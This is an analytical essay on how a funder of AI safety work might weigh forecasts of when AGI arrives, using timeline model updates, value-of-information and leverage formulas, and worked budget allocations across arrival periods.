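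By April 2026 the evidence pointed to an earlier date instead. METR measures AI by the length of the software tasks it can complete, and the AI Futures Project had expected that length to double every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo cut the figure to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5, partly because new AI systems had kept up a fast trend and partly because METR had revised its test. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by one new system, Claude Opus 4.6, to reduce the task length he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. That reduction was based on judgement rather than measurement, and if the length doubles every four months, it alone brings the date forward by about six months.

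The August changes were mostly to the method. The AI Futures Project added the forecasts based on coding speed and revenue. It also allowed for the time it takes to retrain AI systems with better algorithms, which made takeoff somewhat slower. Finally, it assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI down. Any forecaster who had been allowing for a slowdown would get an earlier date by making the same assumption, even without new evidence.

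In November, outside evidence contradicted the model. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's figures that progress at Anthropic was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the fastest in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

They updated the estimate by applying Bayes' rule through simulation. The model produces many futures, and they kept only those in which the speed-up had reached 1.7 times by November 2026. In half of these, the superhuman AI researcher arrived by February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the dates became later, because the remaining futures were accelerating less steeply.

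Filtering works only if the right answer is among the simulations, and such a surprising result is a reason to doubt that. Suppose the group had been 90% confident in the model, under which the observed speed-up had a 4% chance, and had put 10% on the model being badly wrong in a way that made the speed-up 30% likely. Multiplying each credence by the matching likelihood gives 3.6% and 3%, so the group's credence that the model was badly wrong would have risen from 10% to 45%. The group looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion. It also used simpler methods that do not depend on the full model, and most of these put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

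### What a better estimate is worth

Kokotajlo's median AGI estimate moved by almost three years and then returned to roughly where it started. Whether a funder should have followed each move depends on how much doing so would have improved its decisions. Economists call that improvement the value of information.

Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, estimated this for a funder choosing how fast to spend its money. The funder is unsure whether to believe a short-timelines view, with a median of 2027, or a medium one, with a median of 2039. Cook's calculation has four steps:

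1. Take the funder's current credence in the short view and find the spending plan that gives the best chance of AGI going well.
2. Suppose that more research changes the credence, and find the best plan for the new figure.
3. Judge both plans by the new credence.
4. Treat the difference between their results as the gain from the research.

In Cook's main examples, switching from certainty in the wrong view to certainty in the right one improved the chance of success substantially, by about 20% or 35–45% depending on which view was wrong. These are relative gains, so a 40% improvement would turn a 10% chance into 14%.

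Cook is inconsistent about which error is worse. In the post's summary, the larger gain, 40%, goes to a funder who was nearly certain of medium timelines and switches to short ones. In the analysis, however, Cook writes that people who are highly confident in short timelines but mistaken gain the most. Either is plausible, since a funder who spends too early loses the growth on its money, and one who spends too late may still be holding it when AGI arrives. It is safer to conclude that both errors are serious.

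In Cook's model, changing a credence by less than 10 percentage points gained little or nothing, especially for a funder that started near 50–50. This is expected near the best plan, where small departures make little difference. If the loss grew with the square of the error, and a 100-point error meant a 40% loss, a 10-point error would mean a loss of only 0.4%. Cook's results do not follow that curve exactly, and in one version of the model a small change in credence could shift the plan sharply towards early spending.

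Several of the 2022 inputs are out of date. The short view gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2025, which has passed without it. The medium view was the Metaculus forecast of the time, but the median had moved six years earlier, to 2033, by February 2026. Cook also argued that funders were spending far too slowly and should spend faster whichever view was right. That argument relied on Cook and Corlouer's estimate, in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022), that funders spent at most 3% of their capital a year, so anyone using it now needs a current figure. The percentages are therefore only a rough guide. The finding that small changes hardly matter should remain more reliable, because it depends less on particular dates.

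### Finding the point where the decision flips

A funder can avoid most unnecessary forecasting by finding the probability at which its decision would change. Once its estimate is clearly above or below that probability, and no evidence it could get in time is likely to change that, the funder should stop refining the estimate and decide.

The invented funder works out what its quick grant (10 units of good, finishing at the end of 2027) and its slow grant (14 units, finishing at the end of 2031) are worth at different levels of credence in its fast view:

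| Credence in the fast view | Chance of AGI by the end of 2029 | Quick grant | Slow grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 9.5 | 10.6 |
| 39% | 25% | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| 50% | 30% | 9.0 | 8.4 |
| 80% | 44% | 8.5 | 6.2 |

The funder's decision depends on whether the chance of AGI by the end of 2029 is above or below about 25%. The funder's own estimate was 30% before deferring to others and 33% after, both above that threshold. The outside forecasts ranged from 5% to 80%, so some would support the opposite decision. Any further work the funder does on timelines should therefore focus on which group of forecasters to believe.

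If a study would move the funder's credence in the fast view from 50% to either 40% or 60%, the funder would choose the quick grant in both cases, so the study would be worth nothing. A study equally likely to move the credence to 20% or 80% would be useful, because the funder would choose the slow grant at 20% and the quick grant at 80%. The average value would be (10.6 + 8.5) / 2, or about 9.55 units, compared with 9.0 without the study. If each grant costs $1 million, that improvement is worth about $60,000.

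An estimate close to the flip point does not always justify more research. The funder's figures assume no treaty to halt AI. If it includes the 20% chance of the treaty described earlier, and spreads the remaining probability evenly within each period, both grants have an expected value of 9.2 units. It can then choose on other grounds, such as which team it trusts more.

Research also takes time, which matters when AGI may be close. If the more useful study delayed both grants by six months, each would be more likely to finish too late. The average value with the study would fall from 9.55 units to 9.03, almost the same as choosing the quick grant immediately, and the funder would still have to pay for the study.

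## Comparing the value of work aimed at early and late arrival

Leverage is how much good a unit of effort does if AGI arrives in a given period. The hypothetical funder has so far assumed that a dollar aimed at arrival by the end of 2029 has twice the leverage of a dollar aimed at 2030–2036. It gives the two periods probabilities of 30% and 35%, so its next dollar should go to the earlier period if leverage there is more than about 1.2 times as high (35/30).

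Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, replaced the guess with a short formula whose inputs people can argue about separately.

### A formula for early and late work

Nobody knows how hard it is to make advanced AI safe, even to within a factor of ten. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* suggests a simple model for such problems. In the model, people solve the problem once their total effort reaches some threshold, and every doubling of effort within the plausible range is equally likely to be the one that reaches it.

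If the threshold lies between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years, the range spans four factors of ten, so each tenfold increase in effort adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. Going from 100 to 1,000 researcher-years helps as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000, which takes ten times the work.

In general, if the threshold lies between *x* and *y*, the chance that *z* units of effort are enough is ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*). One more unit adds 1/(*z* × ln(*y*/*x*)) to that chance, so the value of extra work is inversely proportional to the total. In the example, an extra researcher-year adds about 0.11 percentage points if the total would otherwise be 100, and 0.011 if it would be 1,000.

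The total covers everything anyone does before AGI arrives, including work that other people do years after the funder's grant. Early arrival leaves less time for that work, so each unit counts for more. This gives Cotton-Barratt's first model:

Value of early work ÷ value of late work = (probability of early arrival ÷ probability of late arrival) × (aim of early work ÷ aim of late work) × (total late effort ÷ total early effort)

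"Aim" here means how relevant today's work will be to the AI that eventually arrives. Aim is usually better for work that targets early arrival, because AI five years from now is easier to predict than AI fifty years from now.

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of each ratio from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. "Early" meant within 20 years of 2015, and "late" meant the 50 years after that. The median answers were 0.22 for probability, 1.5 for aim and 10 for total effort, which multiply to 3.3. By this estimate, extra work on early arrival was more than three times as valuable as extra work on late arrival, even though the researchers thought early arrival was less than a quarter as likely.

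When late effort is uncertain, using the average ratio of late to early effort overstates the value of early work. Suppose late effort will be either 2 or 50 times early effort, with equal probability. A unit of late work is then worth either 1/2 or 1/50 as much as a unit of early work, which averages to 0.26. Early work is therefore 1/0.26 = 3.8 times as valuable per unit, not 26 times, which is the average ratio. The cases in which few people work on the problem later count most, because an extra person helps most then.

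The model can also fail completely. Global Priorities Project gives the example of a task that includes 1,000 units of predictable, repetitive work as well as a part of unknown difficulty, so any effort below 1,000 units cannot succeed. If early arrival left time for only 300 units, work aimed at it would achieve nothing, and the shortage of effort would be a reason not to work on that scenario.

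### If work attracts more work

The first model assumes that work done now has no effect on how much other people do later. This is plainly false in AI safety, where papers attract students who later become supervisors. Cotton-Barratt's second model goes to the other extreme and assumes that total work grows exponentially because existing work draws people in. In this model, raising today's total by 1% makes it 1% higher at every later date.

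When every doubling of effort is equally useful, so is every 1% increase. The calculation therefore depends on how much work each problem has already received instead of the size of the field when AGI arrives. One unit of work is a larger percentage increase for a problem that has received little work so far. The researchers' median answer was that the late problem had received three times as much past work as the early one, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. This makes late work about one and a half times as valuable as early work.

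The answer reverses because in the first model the large number of future researchers makes today's contribution to the late problem less important, while in the second today's contribution is partly responsible for that number. The second formula also leaves out aim, which is reasonable if most of the extra work happens later, when people can see better what to work on. If aim were included, the medians would give 0.99, almost exactly a tie.

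Cotton-Barratt designed the models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie somewhere between them. But the individual inputs varied so much that a different respondent's numbers could easily change the conclusion:

| Ratio | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of early arrival ÷ late arrival | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| Aim of early work ÷ late work | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
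| Total late effort ÷ early effort | 1.4 | 10 | 30 |
| Past late effort ÷ past early effort | 1 | 3 | 10 |

In the first model, multiplying the lowest answers gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. These extremes may combine answers from different people and so exaggerate the disagreement. Still, respondents differed by a factor of 21 on total effort alone.

Cotton-Barratt concluded that neither kind of work is likely to be better than the other by several orders of magnitude, and that conclusion has held up. An excellent grant aimed at one period can therefore beat an ordinary grant aimed at the other, whatever average values the formula gives.

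The hypothetical funder compares periods that are much closer together. Its early period is centered on mid-2028, and 2030–2036 is centered on mid-2033. If cumulative AI safety work grows by 15% a year, it doubles in those five years. With equal aim, leverage is then twice as high for early arrival, which is the figure the funder has been using. It would be 1.6 times as high with 10% annual growth and 3.1 times as high with 25%.

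In the second model, if the same past work counts toward both problems, leverage is equal at any growth rate. Work aimed at the later period is then slightly more valuable because arrival in that period is a little more probable.

### Reasons to weight early arrival more heavily

Greenblatt thinks most people should concentrate on early arrival, mainly because others will have put less effort into the problem by then and because it is easier to aim work at a world that still resembles today's. Greenblatt also considers early arrival riskier and expects work aimed at it to remain useful if AGI comes later.

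**Neglectedness.** This argument has several versions, which are easy to double-count. If AGI arrives early, there will be fewer years in which to work, and fewer people will have joined the field, many of them still inexperienced. Delaney adds that the world is not taking an early, very rapid acceleration in AI seriously, which gives more influence to the few who are. All of these reduce the total effort made before an early arrival, so they belong in a single ratio. Someone who multiplies by 2 for the missing years and again by 2 for the missing people needs to be sure that the first 2 was not already a comparison of total effort.

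Delaney's argument from option value overlaps with this as well. Switching from early to late arrival is easier than the reverse, because a funder that prepares for 2029 and sees no AGI can turn to 2036, but nobody can go back. Imagine a field of 100 people who think AGI is equally likely to arrive at the end of 2029 or at the end of 2032. If they divide their time evenly until the end of 2029, the early date receives 150 person-years of work. The late date also receives 150 by then, plus 300 more afterwards if AGI has not arrived. To give both dates 300 person-years, all 100 people would have to work on the early one first. This gap in total effort is a good reason to start with early arrival, but the formula already measures it.

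How neglected early arrival is depends on how much work others are doing on it. Cotton-Barratt suspected in 2015 that people avoided it because they hate to look silly. Someone who spent twenty years preparing for a 1% chance that AGI would come soon would almost certainly appear to have wasted that time. The pressure may now favour work on early arrival. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord accepts that such work is more concrete and more neglected, but objects to telling everyone to choose projects that produce results within a year or two. If most of the field took that advice, early arrival would stop being neglected. Delaney suggests analysing how the field currently divides its effort between arrival dates, which would help more than further general arguments.

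**Predictability.** If AGI arrives by 2029, the leading companies, their methods and the officials who oversee them will probably be much the same as now. A safety technique designed for current models is likely to still apply, and policy advisers know which officials to advise. This predictability is the "aim" input. Some people also find that a close deadline makes them think more practically, but that would be a separate benefit only if it made their work better as well as more relevant.

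Ord tells Wiblin that a European alternative to American AI would be pointless if AGI were two years away, but might be the most important project of all if it were ten years away. So work aimed at late arrival can include kinds of projects that have no counterpart in work aimed at early arrival.

A good domestic AI law or research on controlling today's models would probably still be worth having if AGI arrived in 2035, but a programme that introduces schoolchildren to AI safety does very little if AGI arrives in 2028. The formula leaves out the later value of early work because it treats early and late work as separate activities.

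Suppose leverage is the same in both periods, so that the funder slightly prefers the later one, by 35 to 30. Now suppose early work keeps half its value if AGI arrives in 2030–2036, while late work has only a fifth of its value if AGI arrives by 2029:

| | If AGI arrives by 2029 | If AGI arrives in 2030–2036 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early work | 30 | 0.5 × 35 = 17.5 | 47.5 |
| Late work | 0.2 × 30 = 6 | 35 | 41 |

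Work aimed at early arrival is now the better choice, although the probabilities and the leverage are the same. The half of that work that carries over to late arrival has to be weighted by the later period's leverage, because by then it is one contribution among many. The argument also weakens if a new way of building AI replaces the current one, since research that depends on the details of today's models might then be useless.

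### Reasons to weight late arrival more heavily

Longer timelines leave more time for the AI safety workforce and its funding to grow. A footnote in the newsletter version of Forethought's research note *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* gives one estimate that the number of people in effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work, grew by 10–20% a year over 2015–2020. It also gives a growth rate of 24% a year for committed money between 2015 and 2021, excluding money from the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, though the amounts it lists, a rise from $10 billion to $29.5 billion, work out at about 20% a year over six years.

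This growth also makes late arrival less neglected, so a funder has to compare how fast a dollar grows with how fast the field grows. A dollar that earns 7% a year becomes $1.40 after five years. If total effort in the field doubles over the same time, each unit of late effort does half as much good, and investing the dollar until then recovers only part of the loss. The advantage of early arrival falls from a factor of 2 to about 1.4. If the dollar pays for recruitment and grows as fast as the field does, the advantage disappears, as in Cotton-Barratt's second model. The two models disagree about whether the funder's own contribution can grow as fast as everyone else's.

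Some work also has to happen in sequence. More money does not speed up treaty negotiations proportionally, and a movement that grows by word of mouth needs years whatever its budget. Delaney counts this as a reason to act on longer timelines, at least for people whose skills suit such work. A funder that has already multiplied a slow grant's value by the survival probability, as in the earlier comparison of two grants, has accounted for this delay and would count it twice by also marking down early arrival as "intractable".

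Delaney's political argument is more specific to the present. If the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen to advocates of AI safety rules, then advocacy that would produce results under a later president has better prospects. This argument applies to American regulation and has little bearing on, for example, safety research inside companies.

### Where risk is high enough to matter and low enough to change

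Whether a dangerous period deserves more effort depends on how dangerous it is. Delaney describes two opposing arguments, "firefighting" and "playing to your outs" (a card player's term for assuming that the cards you need will come).

Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely overall may expect most of the danger to come from unusually early arrival. Delaney gives the example of a person whose typical catastrophe scenario has AGI arriving at their 20th-percentile date. That person should prioritize work aimed at early arrival. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely may reason that humanity survives only if AGI comes late, so work should be aimed at late arrival, where it could succeed.

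Both arguments can be represented by one curve. If the chance of success follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as effort is repeatedly doubled, a small percentage increase in effort raises that chance by an amount proportional to risk × (1 − risk), where risk is the chance of failure. The effect is largest when the risk is 50%.

| Risk if AGI arrives early | Risk if it arrives late | Effect of 1% more effort |
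|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 5.3 times as large for early arrival |
| 95% | 50% | 5.3 times as large for late arrival |

These figures replace the constant gain per doubling in Cotton-Barratt's model, and the funder still has to multiply by the ratio of total late effort to total early effort. If there is twice as much late effort, the second row gives work aimed at early arrival 2/5.3, or about 0.4, times the leverage of work aimed at late arrival.

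Greenblatt acknowledges that the argument from risk depends on how large one thinks the risk is. Early arrival is riskier partly because less safety work will have been done, but the effort ratio already accounts for this, so it is easy to count it twice. In the simple model, where every doubling of effort is equally useful, a higher risk does not by itself make the next unit of work more valuable. Concluding that it does requires a view about where each period sits on the curve.

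A funder that considers early arrival nearly hopeless should also be careful about ignoring it. Suppose its leverage is 1 if AGI arrives late. If AGI arrives early, the funder sees an 80% chance that nothing it does could help and a 20% chance that its leverage would be 5. Its expected leverage for early arrival is then 0.2 × 5 = 1, the same as for late arrival.

### What success is worth at different dates

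All the comparisons so far treat avoiding catastrophe as equally valuable no matter when AGI arrives. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the philosopher Will MacAskill and the researcher Mia Taylor, drops that assumption. It compares three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, the end of 2035 and the end of 2045.

In an AI takeover, AI systems seize control from humanity. A future without takeover could still go badly, for example if a handful of people used AI to rule everyone else, so MacAskill and Taylor separate two ways of doing good. "Takeover impact" is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by how good the future would be without takeover. "Trajectory impact" is the improvement in that future multiplied by the chance that takeover is avoided.

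If *P* is the chance of avoiding takeover and *K* is the value of the future in that case, the total gain from an action is (*P*₂ − *P*₁)*K*₁ + *P*₂(*K*₂ − *K*₁), where 1 marks the situation without the action and 2 the situation with it. The first term is the action's takeover impact and the second is its trajectory impact. Suppose a project raises *P* from 80% to 81% and *K* from 0.27 to 0.28, on a scale where 1 is the best achievable future. Its takeover impact is 0.01 × 0.27 = 0.0027 and its trajectory impact is 0.81 × 0.01 = 0.0081. Because the first term uses the old *K* and the second uses the new *P*, the overlap between the two improvements is counted exactly once.

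To estimate *K*, MacAskill and Taylor each guessed four probabilities per date and multiplied them. Each probability is conditional on humanity having avoided takeover and the failures in the rows above it.

| | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
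| No other global catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough power for people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of moral reflection or of bargaining between value systems | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Product, recalculated | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |
| Product, as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

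On Taylor's guesses, a future without takeover is worth 1.31 times as much if AI research becomes fully automated in 2035 as it is if that happens in 2027. On MacAskill's guesses, it is worth 1.56 times as much. The published products, which are rounded, give ratios of 1.29 and 1.54. Cutting takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.6 points in the 2027 case.

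Taylor's figure for 2045 seems to be a mistake, since the four probabilities multiply to 0.157, not 0.14. Correcting it lowers the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 1.93 to 1.75 on Taylor's guesses. MacAskill's 2045 product is also slightly off, and recalculating it raises his figure for the same advantage from 1.58 to 1.62. Neither correction changes the order of the three dates.

Arrival in 2035 rates best because two trends work against each other. A later date probably means a slower takeoff, more warning and better-prepared institutions. But it also makes China more likely to lead in AI, which MacAskill and Taylor think would raise the risk of concentrated power. They had expected later dates to always be better, but changed their minds after considering China.

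It is easy to count the harm from a Chinese lead more than once across the four rows. Taylor sees a 50% chance that China would gain a decisive advantage in the 2045 case, and about a 50% chance of extreme concentration of power if it did. The first row already excludes the outcomes with extreme concentration of power. Using Taylor's rough figures for the United States as well, a Chinese advantage makes up about 34% of the remaining cases, so the later rows should use 34% instead of 50%. The guesses in those rows aren't explained in enough detail to tell whether they do.

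Much of the difference between 2027 and 2035 also comes from the last two rows, which MacAskill and Taylor describe as "illegible guesses" in several places. MacAskill is particularly unsure about the last row. They acknowledge that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. The ratios of 1.3 and 1.6 are therefore best read as a reminder to include this factor, whose true value could plausibly be 1 or less.

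Forethought tentatively favours work aimed at later dates, such as 2045, for trajectory impact. Work on preventing an AI-assisted coup, for example, is wasted if AI takes over anyway, and takeover is less likely with late arrival, when more safety work should have accumulated and takeoff should be slower. If the chance of avoiding takeover were 60% with early arrival and 90% with late arrival, the same improvement would be worth one and a half times as much in the late case. It is less clear whether the same improvement could be made. People will understand the problems better by 2045, but those now concerned about AI safety may have lost their close connections to the leading projects, especially if governments or Chinese companies run them. Greenblatt considers this the best argument for focusing on late arrival, but does not accept that a large share of work should go to improving futures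 without takeover, or that such work has more leverage later.

A slower takeoff appears in nearly all of these arguments. It gives people time to do more work, makes takeover less likely, and improves the future if takeover is avoided. Counting all three effects is legitimate as long as they are counted separately, as changes to total effort, risk and the value of the future.

### Why funders and direct workers get different advice

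To reduce takeover risk, Forethought recommends that experienced people who can start immediately focus on early arrival, and that funders plan around dates closer to 2035. The value of the future is the same for both groups, but the advice differs because they differ in how much they can reduce the risk quickly.

Experienced researchers and policymakers can start work immediately, and on short timelines such people are scarce. MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that their extra effect on risk in the 2027 case exceeds the 30–50% needed to make up for a less valuable future. Tens of billions of dollars, by contrast, are hard to spend well on short timelines, because there is no time to start organisations or train staff. With more time, funders can scale up gradually. A slow takeoff might also let them use human-level AI systems as researchers, which would need no recruitment and could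 run in as many copies as the funders could pay for.

This reasoning applies more clearly to the whole pool of money than to any one grant. The hypothetical funder's $100 million is small compared with tens of billions, and some of it could go to experienced teams that have more good ideas than they can pay staff to pursue. The advice for direct workers fits those grants better, because the money pays for labour almost immediately. But if larger donors have already funded every such team, an extra dollar for early arrival may do very little.

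The funder can calculate how inefficient early spending could be before the later period becomes the better choice. Suppose its leverage is twice as high for early arrival when money is equally easy to use in both periods. The early period needs a leverage of about 1.2 to be the better choice, which it has as long as an early dollar produces at least 58% as much useful work as a late one. At 40%, the leverage falls to 0.8 and the later period is better.

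### The inputs that decide the result

On the invented funder's distribution, AGI has a 60% chance of arriving within Cotton-Barratt's early period, which ends in 2035, and about a 31% chance of arriving in the 50 years after that. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.9, almost nine times the median answer in 2015. If the other medians had stayed the same, the first model would now give 29 and the second 5.7, so both would favour early work. Those medians are too old to use, but the exercise shows that the models' disagreement in 2015 about which work to favour depended on early arrival being unlikely.

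For the funder's own two periods, probability matters less. Giving weight to other people's forecasts changes the ratio of the two probabilities from 0.86 to 1.2, a modest change compared with the factor of 21 between the 2015 estimates of total effort. Total effort and the extent to which present work attracts further work now deserve most of the attention.

New money could change it considerably. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) values that pledge at $112 billion at the offer price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. If 1% of the founders' pledge went to AI safety, it would be eleven times the invented funder's budget.

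Much of this money may come too late to help if AGI arrives early. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and Pollard reports that it is still unclear which causes the new donors will choose. Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the founders' pledge is also voluntary and revocable, and that its size depends on the share price. Even so, other institutions are preparing for large donors. Manifund, a platform for charitable funding, reports that the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) appointed a director in October 2026 to oversee the expansion of its advice to major philanthropists.

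The effect on leverage depends on when recipients can turn the money into useful work. Suppose total effort would otherwise be 5 units by mid-2028 and 10 by mid-2033:

| New money adds | Total by mid-2028 | Total by mid-2033 | Leverage of early work relative to late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 1 unit by mid-2028, 10 by mid-2033 | 6 | 20 | 3.3 |
| 5 units by mid-2028, and no more after that | 10 | 15 | 1.5 |

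Work aimed at early arrival becomes relatively more valuable if the new money is put to use slowly, and relatively less valuable if it is put to use quickly. Either way, each unit of the funder's own effort does less good than before, whether it is aimed at early or late arrival. The slow case seems more likely, because there are restrictions on selling shares and organisations take time to build.

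Political attention affects the value of a policy team's early work in two opposing ways. Forethought's 2027 case assumes no binding international agreement on advanced AI and no major US government investment in safety research. If officials become more interested, as Congress did when it required a report on AGI by January 2027, the team's early work is better targeted because somebody is waiting for the advice. But the same interest also attracts lobbyists, academics and civil servants, so the team's share of the total effort shrinks. The better targeting could easily outweigh the smaller share for a well-connected team with a proposal ready, while a new organisation that needs two years to become known would mostly see its share shrink.

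The funder can now rebuild the figure it started with. It assumes equal aim, takes a growth rate for total effort, and divides by the extra value of a later future on Taylor's or MacAskill's guesses:

| Growth in total effort | Leverage of early work relative to late | With Taylor's ratio (1.31) | With MacAskill's ratio (1.56) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, if the funder's work grows as fast as the field | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
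| 10% a year | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 15% a year | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 25% a year | 3.1 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

The next dollar should go to work aimed at early arrival wherever the figure is above 1.2. The correction for the value of the future is probably somewhat too large here, since MacAskill and Taylor's dates are eight years apart and the midpoints of the funder's periods are only five years apart. With new money on the way, the funder expects growth near 25% a year, so it keeps 2 as its working figure. It would change its mind if it found that its grants mainly recruit people who will do their best work in the 2030s.

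The same method gives absurd results for arrival after 2036. The funder places half of its probability for those years after 2062, and by then the field's total effort would be about 2,200 times its mid-2028 level if it grew 25% a year. No field grows like that for decades, and this one might well shrink if AGI took a long time to arrive. The funder therefore assumes that a dollar aimed at arrival after 2036 has half the leverage of a dollar aimed at 2030–2036, and treats that number as the least reliable of the three.

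## Dividing resources across arrival dates

Given its leverage estimates, the hypothetical funder should spend its next dollar on work aimed at early arrival. It should not necessarily spend all $100 million there, because each dollar spent on one period makes the next dollar there slightly less useful. After enough spending on one period, the next dollar would do more good in another.

### A rule for dividing the total

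In Cotton-Barratt's first model, returns are logarithmic, so doubling the total effort on a problem halves the value of the next dollar. A period's weight is the probability that AGI arrives during it, multiplied by leverage. The value of the next dollar spent on a period is that weight divided by total spending on the period.

An extra dollar does more good in a period where the ratio of weight to total spending is higher, so the best division makes this ratio equal in every period. Each period's share of the total is then proportional to its weight. Without diminishing returns, all the money would go to the period with the highest weight.

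For this rule, the funder needs leverage at equal effort, meaning how much good a dollar would do in each period if all three had received the same total. The funder cannot use its earlier leverage figure of 2, because that figure came from the smaller total effort behind early arrival, and the rule already divides by total effort. Leverage at equal effort can differ between periods because people can target some work better than other work, and because risk and the value of success vary. Suppose leverage at equal effort is 2 for early arrival, 1.5 for 2030–2036 and 1 for later. The last figure is an average that allows for the 5% chance that AGI never arrives.

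| AGI arrives | Probability | Leverage at equal effort | Weight | Best share of total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2029 | 30% | 2 | 0.600 | 41% |
| 2030–2036 | 35% | 1.5 | 0.525 | 36% |
| Later or never | 35% | 1 | 0.350 | 24% |

A field with $1 billion to spend would put about $407 million, $356 million and $237 million into the three periods. Moderate errors in these shares do little harm. Dividing the money by probability alone, ignoring leverage, would be equivalent to losing 4% of a perfectly divided budget, and a 60/30/10 division would be equivalent to losing about 10%.

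### Allowing for what others spend

The best split across arrival dates applies to all funders' combined spending, so a single funder should use its own money to bring the total closer to that split. Suppose other funders put $540 million into early arrival, $270 million into 2030–2036 and $90 million into later arrival. The hypothetical funder's $100 million brings the total to $1 billion.

Early arrival already has more than its ideal $407 million. The funder cannot move other people's money, so it gives nothing there. It adds its $100 million to the $360 million in the other two periods and divides the $460 million in proportion to their weights, 0.525 to 0.350. The best totals are $276 million and $184 million.

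| AGI arrives | Others spend | Funder adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2029 | $540 million | $0 | $540 million |
| 2030–2036 | $270 million | $6 million | $276 million |
| Later or never | $90 million | $94 million | $184 million |

The funder should spend nothing on work for early arrival, even though it thinks AGI has a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2029 and that this work has the highest leverage at equal effort. If it instead copied the ideal shares and gave $41 million, $36 million and $24 million, its money would do about 73% as much good.

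This conclusion is fragile. The rows below change one input at a time and recalculate the funder's best division.

| Change | By the end of 2029 | 2030–2036 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $6 million | $94 million |
| Others spend $300 million on each period | $73 million | $27 million | $0 |
| Others eventually spend $900 million on later arrival, not $90 million | $0 | $100 million | $0 |
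| Early leverage is 4, not 2 | $25 million | $0 | $75 million |
| Credence in the fast view is 70%, not 50% | $0 | $61 million | $39 million |
| Returns diminish more slowly (square root, not logarithm) | $0 | $48 million | $52 million |

Other funders' spending on later arrival is especially hard to estimate because the estimate has to include everything they will spend before AGI arrives. If 2029 ends without AGI, much of the field will turn to later dates. Counting only today's grants would miss that future spending and make later arrival look more neglected than it is.

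Cotton-Barratt warns that the results of such models depend a good deal on the logarithmic assumption. In the square-root row, the funder's contribution to 2030–2036 rises from $6 million to $48 million, although the probability and leverage figures are unchanged.

### What is known about the actual division

Public data on AI safety funding is not enough to fill in the "others spend" column. *Announcing Trace* (2026) introduces a database covering $2.8 billion in funding and more than 4,500 grants going back to 2003. Users can look up grants by funder, recipient or cause area, but the announcement mentions no way to sort them by the AGI arrival date they target.

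On the available figures, AI safety funding depends heavily on one organisation. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates how much 13 funders will give in 2026. Its estimates add up to about $1.85 billion, with some money counted twice. Coefficient Giving accounts for $1 billion of that total. The next largest funders are the OpenAI Foundation, at $250 million, and Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises major donors, at $200 million.

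According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It now has a team that plans for transformative AI arriving within the next few years. Its other AI teams each cover a subject and hedge across arrival dates. The post gives no separate budget for the short-timelines team, so outsiders cannot tell what share of the money it directs.

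Spending by kind of work is a poor guide to which arrival dates the money is for. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026) counts $764 million in itemised grants, including $326 million for field-building and about $97 million for evaluations, which test what AI systems can do. Field-building includes training students, which takes years and so suits later arrival, but it also includes the British government's AI safety taskforce, whose successor tests the newest models for their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The dataset is also incomplete. It has only $1 million for interpretability, the study of how AI systems work internally, and because it covers only grants, it leaves out research that AI companies pay for themselves.

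*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* also doesn't divide AI funding by AGI arrival date. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by the investor Jaan Tallinn, recommended about $34 million of grants in 2025, with 86% going to AI.

Individual grants can be just as hard to classify. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The grant helps if AGI arrives early and the mathematicians start contributing within a year, but if their main effect is to found an academic field, it helps much more if AGI arrives in the 2040s. A grant's length gives some indication of when it will have an effect. The grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research covers two years, so a good part of its effect should come before the end of 2029.

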